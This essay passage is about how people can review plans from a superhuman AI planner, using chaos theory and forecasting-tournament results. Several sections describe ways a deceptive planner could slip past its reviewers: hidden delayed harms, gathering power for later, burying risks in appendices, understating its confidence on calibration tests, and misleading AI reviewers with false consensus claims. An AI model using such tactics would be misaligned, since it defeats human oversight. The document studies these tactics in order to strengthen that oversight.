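Stopping conditions trade false alarms against delay. Suppose a weekly test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. If one alarm stops the project, there is a 41 per cent chance of stopping it needlessly within a year. Requiring alarms in two consecutive weeks cuts this to about 0.5 per cent, provided the false alarms are independent, but a problem that doubles every week will be twice as large when the project stops. The reviewer should also ask what stopping involves, such as whether it means switching off a pump or abandoning a half-built dam.

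The plan should name who can stop the project and who can restart it. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing has a reason to dismiss a bad reading as a faulty sensor. An automatic stop avoids this, as long as the manager can't change the threshold. Without such a stop, someone who loses nothing by stopping the project should have the authority to do so, and should practise using it before the project begins.

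## Whether shared limits on prediction make superhuman plans easier to review

Someone who approves plans from an AI system may have to judge a planner much more capable than any human. Chaos seems to offer this reviewer some help, because even unlimited intelligence can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year. The argument that this makes review easier has four steps:

1. Beyond the predictability horizon, nobody can tell good plans from bad ones.
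2. A superhuman planner therefore has no advantage over a human reviewer there.
3. The gap between what the planner and the reviewer know is therefore smaller for plans whose success depends on events beyond the horizon.
4. Humans can therefore review such plans more easily.

The first three steps are partly right, but the fourth doesn't follow from them.

### Where the argument comes from

In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson question the assumption that a superintelligence could far outperform humans at nearly everything. It could not do so at tasks humans already do almost perfectly, or at tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. They give noughts and crosses as an easy task and planning many bounces ahead in pinball as an impossible one. Chess lies in between, since computers play it far better than people. The page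 also describes a story in which an AI's remark changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of consequences that ends with factories that can kill everyone. No planner could arrange this, because a chaotic system somewhere in the chain would make the next step unpredictable.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply similar reasoning to running companies and countries. Forecast errors grow as forecasts look further ahead, until the best forecast is no better than a simple rule, such as predicting the average for the time of year. They therefore expect superior intelligence to help an engineer more than a chief executive. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees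 0.85, and mayors 0.6.

AI Impacts replies that the scores may instead reflect companies accepting a less intelligent chief executive to get a more charismatic one. It concludes that intelligence may help less with long-term planning than people expect, but that nobody has shown the advantage to be close to zero. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a planner far outside the human range.

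Barak and Edelman also distinguish an AI adviser to a company from an AI chief executive. The adviser explains how each decision should improve something measurable, such as revenue, while the chief executive follows a long strategy that people have to take on trust. A chess program's queen sacrifice also has to be taken on trust if its only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work outside games. If a plan has 20 steps, and each depends on a separate forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, all 20 forecasts will be right only 12 per cent of the time. A reviewer who rejected every plan too intricate to explain might therefore lose few good ones.

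### How much further the planner can see

The horizon formula for chaotic systems gives the planner's advantage directly. Let $\delta_P$ and $\delta_R$ be the planner's and the reviewer's errors in measuring the present state. If both use the same correct model and tolerate the same error, the difference between their horizons is

$$T_P-T_R\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta_R}{\delta_P}.$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 per day and the tolerated error is 50 units. A reviewer who measures to within 1 unit can forecast 39 days ahead, and a planner who measures ten times more accurately can forecast 62. Another tenfold improvement would extend the planner's forecast to 85 days. In the atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. The planner's extra reach is therefore limited, but it can matter a great deal, since three more days'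 warning of a hurricane is enough time to evacuate a town or buy up all its generators.

This formula covers only errors about the present state. A planner may also have a better model of how people, animals or markets will respond, and then its advantage over a reviewer can grow with lead time. In the earlier example of drug resistance, a planner who knows how strongly the treatment favours resistant bacteria expects them to make up half the population after about 20 generations, while a reviewer who underestimates this effect might expect 131. Chaos does not close this gap, which comes from the planner's better knowledge of how the treatment affects the bacteria.

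People may be partly chaotic too. According to AI Impacts, errors in predicting chaotic activity in nerve cells typically multiply in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. Heninger and Johnson suggest that this could make people harder to manipulate. But a planner can influence reviewers without predicting any one reviewer's thoughts. For example, if it has learned that reviewers approve plans more often when the risks are in an appendix, it can put the risks there.

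Statistics can also stay predictable beyond the horizon. To compare two designs for a dam's spillway, a reviewer needs to know how often large floods happen, not when. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might estimate such statistics better than people can. The first step of the argument therefore holds only for plans whose merits depend on details that nobody can predict.

### Avoiding or controlling what nobody can predict

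Critics of the low-ceiling argument point out that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Expert pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it spends little time bouncing between the bumpers. They can keep a game going for a very long time even though nobody can predict the ball's twelfth bounce.

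A planner can also replace prediction with control, as Ditto's experiment did with the metal ribbon. Fusion experiments use fast magnetic controls to hold a turbulent plasma in place. A planner can also act on something other than the chaotic system. For example, a government that wants less hurricane damage in 30 years can stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts, without forecasting any hurricanes.

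The low-ceiling argument may also rule out plans that have worked. If chaos prevented effective long-term planning, it would have prevented people from reaching the Moon. They succeeded by finding regularities, such as the laws of motion, and by correcting the spacecraft's course on the way. There is no obvious reason to think humans have already found nearly all the useful ones.

These replies convincingly rebut the idea that chaos would keep a superintelligence from achieving much. They also leave the reviewer in a better position than they might suggest, because a plan that avoids unpredictable events depends on fewer forecasts, so there is less to check. However, the planner may be the only one able to predict the results of some plans. If it proposes a drug because its model of the liver shows no danger, a reviewer without that model still has to rely on the planner or run a trial.

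A reviewer can also check how a plan would keep a chaotic system under control. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their actions daily as errors grew. A planner that loses its sensors or its means of acting soon loses control of a chaotic system, so the reviewer can limit what the planner may measure and change, and for how long. A single small nudge may also have little lasting effect on a system with other controllers. If an AI raises the temperature of a room slightly, the thermostat cancels the change. But a plan that needs continuing control also gives the planner continuing power, which may be a bigger risk than any single adjustment.

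### Why a smaller gap is not a better check

Suppose half of all proposed plans are harmful. For consequences within the horizon, the planner judges 95 per cent of plans correctly and the reviewer 75 per cent. Far beyond the horizon, both can only guess, so each is right half the time. The planner's 20-point advantage has disappeared, but the reviewer now makes twice as many mistakes, so the shared limit has weakened the planner without helping the reviewer.

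Shared limits on prediction do help against one danger, a planner that wants to cause harm and hide it. To aim at a particular harmful outcome, the planner has to foresee it. In the example where the reviewer can forecast 39 days ahead and the planner 62, the planner could choose actions that cause a flood on day 50, and the reviewer's forecast would not reveal it. But the planner could not deliberately cause a flood on day 100 in the same way. A flood that late would be an accident, and the reviewer could prepare for it as for other accidents, by keeping a reserve of money or limiting the size of the project.

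This protection has large gaps. The planner can still cause predictable harm in the distant future, for example by choosing a steel that will corrode in 30 years. It can also try to gain money, access or authority now and decide later how to use them, which requires no forecast of the distant future. A reviewer worried about deliberate harm should therefore spend less time searching for intricate chains of events and more time checking what the plan would allow the planner to do afterwards.

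### How far ahead experts can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to collect political forecasts from experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the Cold War. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Barak and Edelman quote their advice to concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone of difficulty", where effort helps most.

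Specialist knowledge can improve forecasts more than five years ahead, depending on the question. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, people who repeatedly forecast much better than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with specialists on 38 questions about risks such as pandemics and AI. Both groups forecast in 2022, and the answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. This fits the idea that greater skill brings little advantage two or three years ahead, but the groups' different strengths could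 also have balanced out.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

Forecasting tournaments now test whether AI systems can predict events better than people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores below, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the humans did better.

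| Season | AI team's score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual program. In summer 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on the site had earlier given this a 15 per cent chance.

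ForecastBench, a separate test, uses the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

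Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, because humans and programs answer the same questions in the same season. They also perform nearly equally well there, so the best AI systems probably do match the best humans on questions of this kind.

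Matching humans at forecasting is not evidence that AI has reached a ceiling. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will level off near the human level. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that trained humans are already close to the limit set by chance in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Alexander expects the next two years to settle this. If AI scores keep improving well past the human level, people were further from the limit than Kapoor and Narayanan think.

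Some evidence is consistent with a low ceiling on predictive accuracy. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters and found none that demonstrably did better than this price. But markets combine many people's knowledge, and some bettors now use AI, so the price may keep improving too.

A small difference in scores can also reflect a useful difference in knowledge. If an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who knows this will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who thinks the chance is 40 per cent will average 0.22. Chance accounts for nearly all of both scores, but the first forecaster would make a good profit if they could bet repeatedly against the second.

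AI forecasters are also much faster and cheaper than human ones. Alexander asked one whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its estimate, which took five minutes and cost 8 dollars, was a 7 per cent chance. A second AI's estimate was 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 per cent. A planner could use such a system to compare thousands of plans, but a reviewer could use one too. Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between a long-term AI planner and humans with AI tools, which makes the gap smaller than it would be with unaided humans.

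Nobody can score those forecasts about colds until 2040. Most tournament questions concern events within weeks or months. A system joins ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after making its forecasts, so its first ranking can't reflect its forecasts of later events. These results therefore give little evidence about how well anyone can predict the effects of a plan that takes decades to play out.

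### Forecasting what a plan would change

A reviewer needs to know what will happen if a plan goes ahead and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, but a new test was not yet finished.

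A correct conditional forecast may not measure a plan's effect. For example, unemployment may be higher if a government adopts a job programme only because governments adopt them when unemployment is about to rise. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study how well AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real economy.

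Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked four language models about 40 policies whose effects economists and social scientists had already measured. The models correctly said whether an outcome increased, decreased or did not change significantly 69 per cent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 94 per cent of the time. The four models' combined accuracy was lowest, at below 40 per cent, on two surprising results. One was an experiment in which fines for collecting children late from day care made parents late more often. The studies were probably in the models' training data, so forecasting the effects of a new policy could be harder.

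Taking the most common of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 per cent, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. When the question included a false claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect, accuracy on questions with three possible answers fell from 72 to 34 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. A planner could therefore mislead an AI reviewer just by describing its own opinion as the consensus.

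Humans and AI can also share a mistake that better knowledge would have avoided. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI did solve one. A 5 per cent event sometimes happens, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. Equal uncertainty in a reviewer and a planner therefore does not mean that nobody could know more.

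### Which plans gain from review

Review is most useful when a plan's success depends on things the reviewer can check and its unpredictable consequences are limited. Suppose a city wants to protect itself from floods over the next 50 years. One plan is to raise the river walls in stages, measuring flood heights every five years. The reviewer can inspect each stage without forecasting the weather. Another plan is to build a new district on low ground because the planner's model predicts that rainfall will decline. If the model is wrong, the city can't easily move the houses. Even if nobody can forecast rainfall, the reviewer can see that the second plan depends much more on rainfall than the first.

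Shared limits on prediction help less with a plan to change how people behave, such as a new pension system. The reviewer may find its effects hard to foresee because the planner understands people better, and may have no way to tell whether that is the reason or the effects depend on chance. The reviewer would learn more from a small trial than from discussing how predictable the world is.

### Confidence beyond the horizon

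A reviewer has reason to doubt a planner that claims to know exactly what will happen long after the prediction horizon. Suppose it gives a 95 per cent chance of rain on a certain day next year, in a place where it rains on half of all days. If it has no useful information about that day, its expected Brier score is 0.45, whereas a forecast of 50 per cent would have an expected score of 0.25 (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, gives some evidence that overconfidence hurts forecasters' results in practice. Among the prizewinning programs in one tournament, those that avoided extreme probabilities tended to do better, probably because one very confident mistake can cancel a season's gains.

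High confidence about a distant outcome can also be justified. A planner can be almost certain that July will be warmer than January in London, because the seasons are predictable. A dam operator can be 95 per cent sure of the reservoir's level in three months if the gates can correct for almost any likely rainfall. The operator's confidence comes from being able to control the level, so the reviewer should ask what the operator will do when it starts to drift. The answer may include actions that the plan did not mention.

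A reviewer can test a planner by asking it to forecast the same quantity at several lead times, such as 1, 10, 30 and 100 days. Unless the quantity is controlled or follows a known trend, the probabilities should move towards the long-run frequencies as the lead time grows. If they don't, the planner should explain why the quantity is so predictable that far ahead. A planner that expects this test can understate its confidence, so the reviewer should also score its shorter-range forecasts once the outcomes are known.
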